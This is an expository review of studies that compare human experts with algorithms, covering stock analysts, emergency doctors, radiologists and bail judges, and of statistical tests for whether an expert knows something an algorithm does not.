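Stock analysts study a small number of companies closely and publish forecasts of their share prices and profits. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an "AI analyst" to compete with them. The system, described in their 2021 draft, combined several machine-learning methods and predates today's general-purpose AI models. For each analyst's forecast, it produced its own for the same share and date. It was trained on the previous five years of data and used only information that was public by that date, including company accounts, official filings and economic statistics. Cao and colleagues withheld the analysts' forecasts from it.

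IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023) reports that the AI analyst beat 54.5 percent of the human target-price forecasts made from 2001 to 2018. The version behind this figure also used news and social media. Earlier drafts, which covered somewhat different years and inputs, put the share at 53.7 and 55.9 percent. The margin is small, but luck is an unlikely explanation because the sample is so large, with 948,054 forecasts by 11,341 analysts in Cao and colleagues' 2022 draft.

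Cao and colleagues also write that they kept improving the system until they were confident it could beat the analysts. If they judged its progress on the same years they report, some of the margin may come from choosing the design that happened to do best on those years. In the 2021 draft, a simpler algorithm, an ordinary regression, beat only 19.3 percent of the analysts' forecasts. Experts in this field therefore easily beat one standard kind of formula, though a formula with few inputs and cautious weights might have done better.

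The analysts' weakness was mostly bias. The 2022 draft describes an algorithm that learned to predict the analysts' errors, which can come from incentives as well as psychology, and then removed the predictable part from their forecasts. The original forecasts beat the AI analyst 44.2 percent of the time, and the corrected ones beat it 48.2 percent of the time. The correction closed about 69 percent of the gap between the analysts' original result and a 50 percent win rate. Apparently the analysts knew almost enough to match the system but did not use everything they knew in their forecasts.

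Human analysts kept an advantage with companies that are hard to understand from public accounts, such as those with many intangible assets like patents, software and brands. Accounts record the cost of a factory quite well but give little indication of whether a new drug will work or a brand is losing its appeal. An analyst who has followed the industry for years may have a good idea. Humans also did better with small companies whose shares seldom trade, and with companies in financial distress. Distress is relatively rare, so an algorithm has few past cases to learn from, and each failing company tends to fail in its own way. The AI analyst was stronger when the public information was clear but there was too much for a person to read in full.

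These findings fit the idea that experts win when good cues exist but nobody has recorded them in a usable form. They also fit the idea that the system had too little data on unusual companies and the analysts reasoned better from the same facts. Some details also changed between drafts. The 2021 draft listed complex companies among the AI analyst's strengths, while the 2022 draft listed complex companies with many intangible assets among the humans' strengths. The humans' advantage with intangible assets appears in both drafts and in the published article.

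When Cao and colleagues added the analysts' forecasts to the system's inputs, the combination beat the original system 55.8 percent of the time. It also avoided about three-quarters of the analysts' extreme errors and about a third of the system's. The analysts' forecasts must therefore have contained useful information that the system lacked, even though the system was more accurate overall.

Vendors began selling data such as satellite images of store parking lots, which show how busy a chain is before it reports its sales. Analysts who covered companies tracked by these data then improved relative to the AI analyst, which did not have the data. The improvement came mainly at brokerages that had hired people with AI skills, so the extra data seem to have helped those who had the tools to process them.

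Cao and colleagues came closer to equal case data than to any of the other three kinds of equality. They assumed that analysts have no inside information, because since 2000 an American regulation has generally prohibited companies from telling selected people important news before the public. But analysts can still talk to managers, try the products and visit the stores, and small facts that are harmless individually can be informative together. Analysts can also read one another's forecasts, so their forecasts were not independent of each other, whereas the system made its forecasts without access to theirs. Background knowledge and tools were clearly unequal.

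### Newer comparisons with analysts

In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was slightly more accurate than human analysts with essentially the same observable information. After the financial data company FactSet added generative AI to its platform, the analysts' forecasts in the affected reports became less accurate, while the random forest's accuracy on the same reports did not decline significantly. This suggests that the companies had not become harder to predict. The analysts may have had more material than they could attend to.

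Smaller language models, at least, have done less well. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, gave 13 freely available models the management discussion from companies' quarterly reports and had them predict the next quarter's earnings per share. The strongest models came closer to the true figure than the median analyst did in about 40 to 43 percent of cases, and closer than the best analyst did in 22 to 25 percent. Telling the models to start with the analysts' average and adjust it hardly changed how often they beat the median analyst.

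The models lost even though they had more case data. They could read the new quarterly report, whereas the analysts had made their forecasts before it came out. The models also received a summary of the analysts' forecasts, so the two sets of forecasts were not independent. Either the analysts' knowledge of the companies outweighed these advantages, or the models used their material badly. The largest model had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small for 2026, so stronger models might well do better.

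Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, tested better-known systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini, as stock pickers. The systems made financial mistakes and relied on outdated or invented information, but could outperform the market when people guided and supervised them. That success was partly due to the supervisors, and it doesn't show that the systems can outperform an analyst.

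Language models also raise a problem that the older studies did not have. A model that predicts a company's 2019 results may have been trained on text that reports them, in which case the algorithm has side information that the expert lacks. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) examined this problem in forecasts of companies' capital spending. For periods after the model's training data ended, its forecasts still had some value but lost the part of their apparent accuracy that came from memorized outcomes. A fair contest with analysts therefore has to use events from after the training data ended. Wang and colleagues used reports from 2001 to 2024, so their models may have memorized some of the earnings they had to predict, yet the analysts still beat them most of the time.

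## How can one test whether an expert knows something the algorithm does not?

The stock analysts in Cao and colleagues' study were less accurate than the AI analyst, but adding their forecasts to the system still improved it. An expert can therefore be less accurate than an algorithm and still have side information worth using. This matters when automating a decision, because any algorithm limited to the case data will miss whatever else the expert's judgments contain. If they contain nothing else, a good enough algorithm can replace her without losing accuracy.

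### Why accuracy can't settle it

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use a small mathematical model to show that the two questions are separate. In medical terms, suppose the severity of an illness is

Y = X + U + chance

where X is a lab result between −2 and 2, U is how ill the patient looks, from −1 to 1, and chance has a variance of 1. The algorithm gets only the lab result. It predicts X, which is the best anyone can do from the file, and its average squared error is 1.33. The doctor sees both X and U but notices only whether each is above or below zero. She counts +1 or −1 for each, adds them up, and is inconsistent enough to add random variation of her own, again with a variance of 1. Her error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's. Even after the best possible rescaling of her predictions, it is 1.92.

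A second doctor never looks at the patient and predicts from the sign of the lab result alone, with the same inconsistency as the first. His error is the same as the first doctor's, 2.67, so comparing their accuracy cannot show that only the first has anything to add to the algorithm. If we remove the part of her prediction that comes from the lab result and add a quarter of what is left to the algorithm's prediction, the algorithm's error falls from 1.33 to 1.21. Doing the same with the second doctor's predictions would only add noise.

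Winning doesn't prove that an expert has side information either, since the algorithm may fall short of the best prediction the data allow.

### The swap test

Alur and colleagues' test uses pairs of cases with the same data. If two patients have identical files, no algorithm can tell them apart. If the doctor can't either, chance determines which patient gets the more worrying prediction, and swapping her two predictions should not make them less accurate on average. In statistical terms, the test's hypothesis is that outcomes and expert predictions are independent given the case data.

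1. Choose pairs of cases whose data are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Flip a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, exchange the expert's two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the expert's errors in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the coin flips many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of shuffled versions in which the expert makes fewer errors than she really made, settling ties by a coin toss.

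That share is the p-value, the chance that an expert without side information would do as well as this one. A small p-value is evidence that the expert has side information.

Suppose a doctor has decided whether to admit each of eight patients, who form four pairs with identical files. In each pair, one patient later had a complication and the other did not.

| Pair | Patient with a complication | Patient without one | Effect of a swap |
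|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admitted | Sent home | Two more errors |
| 2 | Admitted | Sent home | Two more errors |
| 3 | Admitted | Sent home | Two more errors |
| 4 | Admitted | Admitted | No change |

The doctor made one error, the needless admission in pair 4. Four coin flips can come out in 16 equally likely ways. In two of them, pairs 1 to 3 all stay as they were and there is still one error. The other 14 give three, five or seven errors. No arrangement has fewer errors than the real one, and the two ties count as half each, so the p-value is 1/16, or about 6 percent. This is suggestive but just misses the usual 5 percent standard. With ten pairs like the first three, the p-value would be about 1 in 2,000. If the doctor had got pair 3 the wrong way round, it would be 31 percent.

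When the data include exact measurements, identical cases are hard to find and the pairs will only be similar. A doctor may then have treated two patients differently because of a small difference in their files. Alur and colleagues prove that the chance of wrongly detecting side information is at most

α + [1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ] + 1/(K + 1)

Here α is the chosen standard, such as 5 percent, L is the number of pairs, and K is the number of shuffles. The quantity ε measures how far the worst-matched pair is from a fair coin flip, and is zero when all matches are perfect. If the true odds in that pair are 51 to 49, ε is 0.01, and with 100 pairs the middle term is 63 percent. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual risk may be much lower, but the test is most trustworthy when the matches are exact.

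### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard rule for this decision, uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse, hemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. It runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

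An admission counted as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Sending a patient home counted as a mistake if they died or came back with bleeding within 30 days. About 42 percent of patients had one of these outcomes.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Hit rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
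| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The rule with a cutoff of 1 missed slightly more sick patients than the doctors did, but it hospitalized fewer patients who weren't sick. Based on these figures, a hospital might well let the score decide whom to admit.

The swap test gives a different impression. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs, because in the rest the two patients had the same outcome or the doctors had made the same decision about both. In those 44 pairs, the doctors' original decisions were right for both patients in 42 and wrong for both in 2 (p < 0.001).

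The score sorts measurements such as hemoglobin into broad bands, so the doctors' advantage might have come from seeing the exact numbers. Alur and colleagues repeated the test with the original measurements. The doctors still ordered 36 of 42 informative pairs correctly, though none of the 1,000 pairs was now an exact match. Another explanation is that doctors ask about things the score leaves out, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

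If the result holds, it applies to every algorithm that uses only these nine inputs, however sophisticated, but not to one with more inputs, such as a score that included blood thinners. Because the test pools the doctors' decisions, it doesn't show which of them have side information. It also doesn't show how to use that information. Alur and colleagues treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for people and algorithms to do better together. Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, because an expert with real side information can fail if there are too few informative pairs.

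A more serious problem is that the doctors' decisions could affect the outcomes. Only someone in the hospital can have an urgent procedure, and some patients who had one might have recovered at home without it. Suppose doctors admitted patients by flipping a coin, 40 percent of those admitted had a procedure, and 10 percent of those sent home came back. Among informative pairs, the admitted patient would have the bad outcome six times out of seven (0.4 × 0.9 against 0.1 × 0.6), and the test would detect expertise where there was none. Alur and colleagues think the risk is small here because they could see who came back and because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decides on procedures. Those facts reduce the problem but don't remove it. The doctors' 42 to 2 record is much more lopsided than six to one, so they probably did know something, though perhaps less than the p-value suggests.

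The problem is unavoidable when experts act to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the idea to college advisers, who learn about students' interests and struggles in regular meetings and then decide whom to help. It tests whether their interventions were related to students' grades and persistence after controlling for all the information an algorithm could use, and sets out a causal model for interpreting any such relation. It reports both statistical and qualitative evidence that the advisers had expertise beyond that information.

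### Cases that no algorithm in a class can tell apart

Even nine simple inputs split 2,893 of the bleeding patients into 669 groups with identical data, most of them tiny. With X-ray images, identical cases don't exist. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical cases with a looser idea called algorithmic indistinguishability. They first choose a class of algorithms, such as all decision trees with up to five levels or eight particular programs. A group of cases is indistinguishable if, within the group, the predictions of every algorithm f in the class are almost unrelated to the outcome:

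|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α for every f in the class

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. α is now a small number that sets how much remaining predictive power is acceptable. If the class contains a single algorithm, patients who get the same score from it form such a group. For larger classes, a computer can keep refining a prediction until no algorithm in the class improves it much within any group of similarly rated cases.

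The expert's predictions are used only within these groups. For each group, an analyst uses past cases to estimate how outcomes varied with the expert's predictions. The analyst then assigns each new case to its group and uses the expert's prediction to adjust the estimate up or down. If her past predictions in a group were unrelated to the outcomes, every new case in that group gets the group's average, whatever she predicts.

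Alur and colleagues prove that, within every group,

error with expert input + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of any algorithm in the class + 2α

where error means average squared error and Ŷ is the expert's prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof has two steps. Since no algorithm in the class can predict much within the group, none can beat the group's average by more than 2α. And fitting a straight line to the expert's predictions improves on the average by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² divided by the variance of Ŷ, which can't exceed 1/4 on this scale.

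Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and a doctor flags 70 percent of the ill and 30 percent of the healthy. Predicting the average of 50 percent for everyone gives a squared error of 0.25. Predicting 70 percent for flagged patients and 30 percent for the others lowers it by 0.04, to 0.21. The covariance is 0.10, so the guaranteed gain is this same 0.04 minus the allowance of 2α. If α were 0.02, the allowance would cancel the whole gain. The guarantee is useful only if the groups are very uniform. It also assumes that the analyst has found the right groups and has plenty of data.

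In their main test, Alur and colleagues compared three radiologists with eight leading programs from a public competition at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, on 500 chest X-rays. The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the three radiologists and the programs did not differ significantly. But all eight programs diagnosed atelectasis in the same 148 patients (29.6 percent). Among these patients, whom the programs could not tell apart, the radiologists' answers still had some relation to the correct ones.

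| Judge | Collapsed lungs detected | Healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|
| All eight programs | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% |

These percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. Radiologist 1 correctly identified 18 of the healthy patients but missed 17 of the sick ones. Radiologists 1 and 3 each got 107 answers right, compared with 106 for the programs and 97 for radiologist 2. So the radiologists' answers contained information that the programs' answers lacked, but letting a radiologist decide these cases would have added at most one correct diagnosis.

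The radiologists also saw only the same images as the programs, so their advantage must come from reading the images differently, and a better program could remove it. Some of the advantage may not be real, because other radiologists supplied the correct answers and may share the same habits and mistakes. Results were similar for two of the four other conditions in the study, and the remaining two had too few cases to judge.

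Another of their experiments is closer to a test of side information. Non-experts looked at photos of groups that had just tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. They could see everything in the photos, while the algorithms got only 33 facts about each one, such as the number of people and their ages. An algorithm built from decision trees was right 72 percent of the time, and the best group of guessers 67 percent. But the guesses were still related to success within every set of photos that shallow decision trees could not tell apart.

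In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the bleeding patients again. They sorted the patients into seven groups that decision trees with up to three levels could not split further, and the doctors' decisions were still informative within the groups. But when they used those decisions to predict outcomes for 724 new patients, the squared error fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

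The doctors may still be worth consulting about some patients. One policy left a single group of patients to the doctors and automated the decision for the other 86 percent. Among patients without a bad outcome, it cut needless admissions from 77 percent to 54 percent, but its sensitivity was 97.4 percent, below the 99 percent that guidelines call for. Alur and colleagues evaluated all 2,187 possible policies of this type on the same 724 patients, so the policies that look best probably do so partly by luck.

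### Knowledge that doesn't change the decision

When the answers are yes or no, the relative cost of missed cases and false alarms doesn't affect the swap test, because every swap that matters adds or removes one of each. Alur and colleagues count this as a strength. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, objected that hospitals need to consider those costs, and that a doctor's extra knowledge is useful only if it changes what someone should do.

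There was already some work on measuring information by its payoff. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) estimated that, in one task, AI predictions offered about 65 percent of the benefit that perfect use of all the information could bring, and people's own decisions about 15 percent. Shah and colleagues apply the same principle to individual cases with a quantity they call boundary regret. Start with the action that looks best given the algorithm's estimate. Then update the estimate with the expert's opinion. Boundary regret is how much worse the original action now looks than the best available one:

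boundary regret = (expected reward of the best action after the update) − (expected reward of the original action after the update)

The expert's extra information has no value for a decision whenever the original action is still best. For example, an algorithm gives a patient a 30 percent chance of a serious bleed, and the choice is to admit her or send her home. A doctor is worried about a quarter of such patients, and 60 percent of those have a serious bleed. The doctor is reassured about the rest, and 20 percent of those have one. These figures average out to the original 30 percent (0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20).

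If either kind of correct decision earns 1 point and errors earn nothing, it is best to admit anyone whose chance is above one half. The algorithm would send this patient home, for an expected score of 0.70 points. If the doctor is worried, admitting the patient is worth 0.60 and sending the patient home 0.40, so boundary regret is 0.20. If she is reassured, the regret is zero. The average regret is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Following the doctor's advice yields 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.75 points, 0.05 more than following the algorithm alone.

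If a correct admission is instead worth 5 points, because missing a serious bleed is five times as bad as a needless admission, it is best to admit anyone whose chance of a serious bleed is above one sixth. The algorithm puts the patient's chance at 30 percent and admits. That is the right decision whether the doctor is worried or reassured, since even a reassured doctor's patient has a 20 percent chance, which is above the cutoff. Boundary regret is zero in both cases, so consulting the doctor cannot improve the decision. Her opinion still improves the prediction as much as before, lowering the squared error from 0.21 to 0.18.

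Shah and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that the expected gain from consulting an expert always equals average boundary regret. Updated estimates average out to the original one, so keeping the original action is worth the same on average whether or not anyone consults the expert. The whole gain therefore comes from the cases in which the action changes.

They then tested the idea on chest X-rays from the same collection. Five radiologists had looked for five conditions in 500 images, which gives 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. For each radiologist, the majority vote of the other four counted as the correct answer. Shah and colleagues estimated how much each reading improved one image-reading algorithm's prediction and how much boundary regret the reading produced, then correlated the two under three sets of costs.

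| Costs | Act if probability is above | Average correlation | Combinations with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 1/2 | .48 | 25 of 25 |
| Missed disease five times as bad | 1/6 | −.05 | 15 of 25 |
| False alarm five times as bad | 5/6 | −.11 | 0 of 7 |

With equal costs, the readings that added the most knowledge also tended to be the most useful for decisions. With unequal costs, this link disappeared or slightly reversed. In the last row, 18 of the 25 combinations had no cases with boundary regret. Even among the tenth of cases in which radiologist and algorithm disagreed most, 97 percent of readings did not change the best action.

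The negative correlations matter less than they appear to. The −.11 is based on seven combinations. When Shah and colleagues extended the test to eight radiologists and six versions of the algorithm, the three averages were .47, .20 and −.06, so the link weakened in the middle case but did not vanish. A correlation near zero shows only that extra knowledge was a poor guide to which cases the radiologists should review. Having them review half the cases still produced large gains when missed disease was the worse error. When false alarms were worse, the gains were close to zero however the cases were chosen.

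When both types of error were weighted equally, choosing half the cases for radiologist review by expected boundary regret raised the hit rate by 33 percentage points. Choosing the cases closest to the algorithm's cutoff raised it by 28 points, and choosing those where the radiologist was expected to add the most knowledge raised it by 25. A gain of 33 points means the algorithm alone was wrong in at least 33% of cases, and radiologists would have less to correct with a stronger algorithm.

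The calculation also depends on assumptions that a hospital may not meet. It needs a fixed list of actions and agreed costs. If the only decision is whether to admit, a doctor's worry about a patient who will be admitted anyway has no value. The same worry could be very valuable if the hospital must also choose between an ordinary ward and intensive care. The probability estimates must also be accurate. In simulations, moderate errors in them made the expert's opinion appear valuable in up to half of the cases where it was worthless. Boundary regret also measures what the information is worth to someone who uses it perfectly, and radiologists working with AI advice cannot be expected to do that.

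### Replacing individual doctors

An employer may ask the simpler question of whether an algorithm would do better than a particular doctor. *Statistical tests for replacing human decision makers with algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2023) studied free health checks for Chinese couples planning to have a child. It compared 584 doctors, each with more than 300 cases, with an algorithm that predicted abnormal births.

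Each doctor's decisions give only one point to compare with the algorithm's ROC curve, and a few hundred cases leave that point uncertain. Feng and colleagues therefore replaced a doctor only if some cutoff for the algorithm would very probably give both a higher sensitivity and a lower false alarm rate than the doctor's. The algorithm replaced 175 doctors (30 percent) under one version of the test and 269 (46 percent) under another. On new cases, replacing the 269 raised overall sensitivity from 23 to 33 percent and cut false alarms from 21 to 19 percent. The doctors were easy to beat because they had flagged abnormal and normal births at almost the same rate.

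Testing doctors one at a time avoids an error that can arise when comparing an algorithm with their average. Suppose the results of a cautious doctor and a relaxed doctor both lie exactly on the algorithm's curve. Because the curve bends, the point halfway between them lies below it, so their average looks worse than the algorithm even though neither doctor is.

The method assumes that each doctor weighs false alarms against missed problems the same way for every patient, so a doctor who sensibly accepts more false alarms when a missed problem would be especially harmful could look incompetent. Doctors with few cases are also hard to replace because their point is so uncertain, which protects beginners regardless of their skill.

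These tests compare accuracy, so they can't detect a doctor like the one in Alur and colleagues' first example, who predicts worse than the algorithm but notices how ill the patient looks. A hospital that replaced her with the algorithm would gain accuracy but lose the information she picks up from looking at patients. It could first run a swap test on her past decisions, though a few hundred cases might contain too few informative pairs to reach a conclusion.

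## Do experts do better when they may overrule the algorithm?

A hospital can show a doctor the algorithm's answer and let her make the final decision, so that what she notices at the bedside still counts. For yes-or-no decisions, this is more accurate than using the algorithm alone only if the algorithm is wrong more than half the times she overrules it.

### Early experiments

Goldberg showed some of his judges the rule's result for each MMPI profile. They became more accurate but still did worse than the rule alone. Leli and Filskov did the same in their study of brain dysfunction. According to the 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, seeing the rule's result raised the experienced clinicians from 58 to 75 percent correct and the inexperienced ones from 63 to 68 percent. Any of them could have reached 83 percent by copying the rule's answers. How much they improved seemed to depend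 on how much they relied on the rule.

These clinicians had little time to learn where the rule went wrong. Judges who see the same algorithm's advice for years have a better chance of learning this.

### Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who made 37,855 bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for everyone with the highest new-arrest score, about 16 percent of cases.

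The judges see the scores in a report that also lists information the algorithm does not use, including race, homelessness, details of the charge and warnings from a pretrial officer. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall.

This court is unusually well suited to testing overrides. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again), so it is clear what they should predict. They usually decide from the report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew.

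A judge who releases 95 percent of defendants and one who releases 70 percent can't be compared fairly by their misconduct rates alone, because the stricter judge can leave out more of the risky people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the city had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. A judge's overrides do harm if

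(misconduct rate among those the judge released) − (misconduct rate among the same share of defendants with the lowest scores)

is above zero.

The second rate is hard to estimate because the algorithm would have released some defendants whom the judges detained, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rotation of judges. Within a shift, chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets, so all judges face a similar mix of people.

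1. Take all defendants at or below a certain risk score.
2. For each judge, find the share of these defendants released and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Fit a straight line through the 62 judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. Its value there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone at or below that score went free.
4. Repeat this for other scores, and read off the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

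Many judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line often doesn't have to extend far. It gives a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, to 15.9 percent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. When the researchers replaced the city's point system with a more sophisticated machine-learning algorithm, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95 percent.

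They also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, but this is less certain. Out of 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, and about 132 of those, or 16 percent, committed misconduct. If releasing all 1,000 would have led to 147 cases of misconduct, only 15 of the 170 detained people, or 9 percent, would have committed it. The judges would then have detained safer people than they released. That is possible, but the estimated rate of 14.7 percent if everyone were released has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true rate were 15.7 percent, the detained would have been about as risky as the released.

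The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more secure. Angelova and colleagues also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possible outcome beyond that point. At least 87 percent of the judges still did worse. This result depends on the random assignment of cases, without which the data would fit any share from 0 to 98 percent.

### What set the better judges apart

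A judge's results in the first half of the period correlated .64 with the results in the second half, after allowing for statistical noise, so luck alone does not explain why some judges did better. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and they had similar experience and political affiliations. The only background that mattered was police work, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

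Much as Goldberg had done with his psychologists, Angelova and colleagues then built one algorithm that imitated the better judges' decisions from the recorded facts and another that imitated the weaker judges' decisions. The two copies had almost the same misconduct rates, so both groups were using the recorded facts in much the same way, and the difference between them lay in what they did with everything else. The better judges did better than their copy and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, but this was bound to happen once the copies turned out alike, because the researchers had sorted the judges by their results.

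The weaker judges seem to have reacted to the wrong things. They were less willing than the better judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither strongly predicts misconduct. They were more willing to release defendants whom the pretrial officer had flagged as a threat or for a similar reason, though those flags do predict misconduct. After a hearing in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

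When they released defendants, the better judges also ordered supervision 13 percentage points more often than the weaker judges and drug or alcohol conditions 9 points more often, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. Some of the better judges' success may therefore have come from helping defendants stay out of trouble rather than from better predictions of who would reoffend.

### Why a judge beat the algorithm in Wisconsin

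A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these results. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data from 1,891 cases in which a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses age and nine facts about criminal history.

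Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 70 to 76 percent, but the judge's error rate did not change detectably. Always following the recommendation would have produced more errors than the judge made, most clearly when the outcome was a new violent crime.

Randomization lets researchers compare the judge's errors with and without the recommendation, even though they can't know what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Both groups of cases should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. Suppose that per 1,000 cases, the judge sets cash bail 3 more times with the recommendation, and 5 fewer people given a signature bond go on to offend. Then the judge must have set cash bail for 5 more would-be offenders and 2 fewer harmless people. The algorithm decided no cases alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate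 only upper and lower limits when comparing its errors with the judge's.

The algorithm did worse mainly because it was harsher. It recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judge working alone set it in 25 percent. Only about 5 percent of the cases led to a new violent crime, so nearly every additional demand for bail counts as an error. Suppose 5 of 100 defendants would commit a violent crime if released. If the algorithm sets bail for all 5 and for 31 others, it makes 31 errors. If a judge sets bail for 25 people, including only 1 of the 5, the judge makes 24 needless demands and misses 4 offenders, for 28 errors. The judge makes fewer errors even though picking 25 people at random would catch slightly more offenders on average.

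The trial therefore shows that Dane County should not let this algorithm decide with this cutoff. It doesn't show that the judge is better at telling who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues tested that by holding the release rate fixed. A county could remove much of the Wisconsin algorithm's disadvantage by setting it to recommend bail less often.

The result also depends on how the two kinds of error are weighed. For violent crime, the judge was clearly preferable if a needless demand for bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed offender. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below those thresholds, neither side was clearly better. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a general-purpose AI model, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge.

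### When experts ignore the advice

The small effect of the recommendations in Wisconsin is typical. Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on criminal courts in *Man and machine* and concluded that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

An algorithm's advice can't improve decisions if experts ignore it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two equally accurate models that disagreed on which tenth of the ranking more than 70 percent of the applicants belonged in, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Showing officers the more favorable score hardly changed an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart. This protected applicants from an arbitrary choice of model,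 but it also suggests that the officers gave the score little weight.

Explicit recommendations may be harder to ignore than scores. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases where judges received a recommendation with cases where they did not, and found that lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for releasing someone who later commits a crime if the algorithm recommended release.

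### Radiologists with an AI's opinion

An expert may also pay attention to the advice but use it badly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions. The radiologists saw the image alone, with an AI's estimates of the chance of disease, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had been trained on about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to histories. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

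The AI's area under the ROC curve was .85, better than 78 percent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own closer, shrinking the gap by 18 percent. Yet their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4 percent longer.

Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by only 4 percent. Even this figure may be slightly too high, because the five specialists had also seen the histories. Reading the same history could bring a radiologist closer to the specialists' opinion whether or not that opinion was right.

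The AI's advice had no effect on average because its benefits and harms canceled out. It helped when the AI was confident that there was no disease and hurt when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who had been confident that the patient was healthy. A radiologist who used the AI's estimates correctly would not become less accurate on average in any of these situations, since she could always ignore an uninformative estimate.

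Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that explain the pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both were based partly on the same image. Suppose a quarter of patients have a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray is three times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. The shadow triples the odds of disease from 1:3 to 1:1, or a 50 percent chance. If the AI's estimate is also 50 percent, based on the same shadow, the radiologist learns nothing from it. But if she treats the estimate as independent evidence, she will triple the odds again and arrive at 75 percent.

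Combining the two by formula can avoid this mistake. When Agarwal and colleagues combined the AI's estimates with the radiologists' unassisted readings of the image and history, the area under the curve rose to .88. The radiologists' readings therefore added information to the AI's estimates, but the radiologists lost this benefit when they combined the two themselves. Agarwal and colleagues recommend leaving most patients' diagnoses either to the AI or to an unassisted radiologist.

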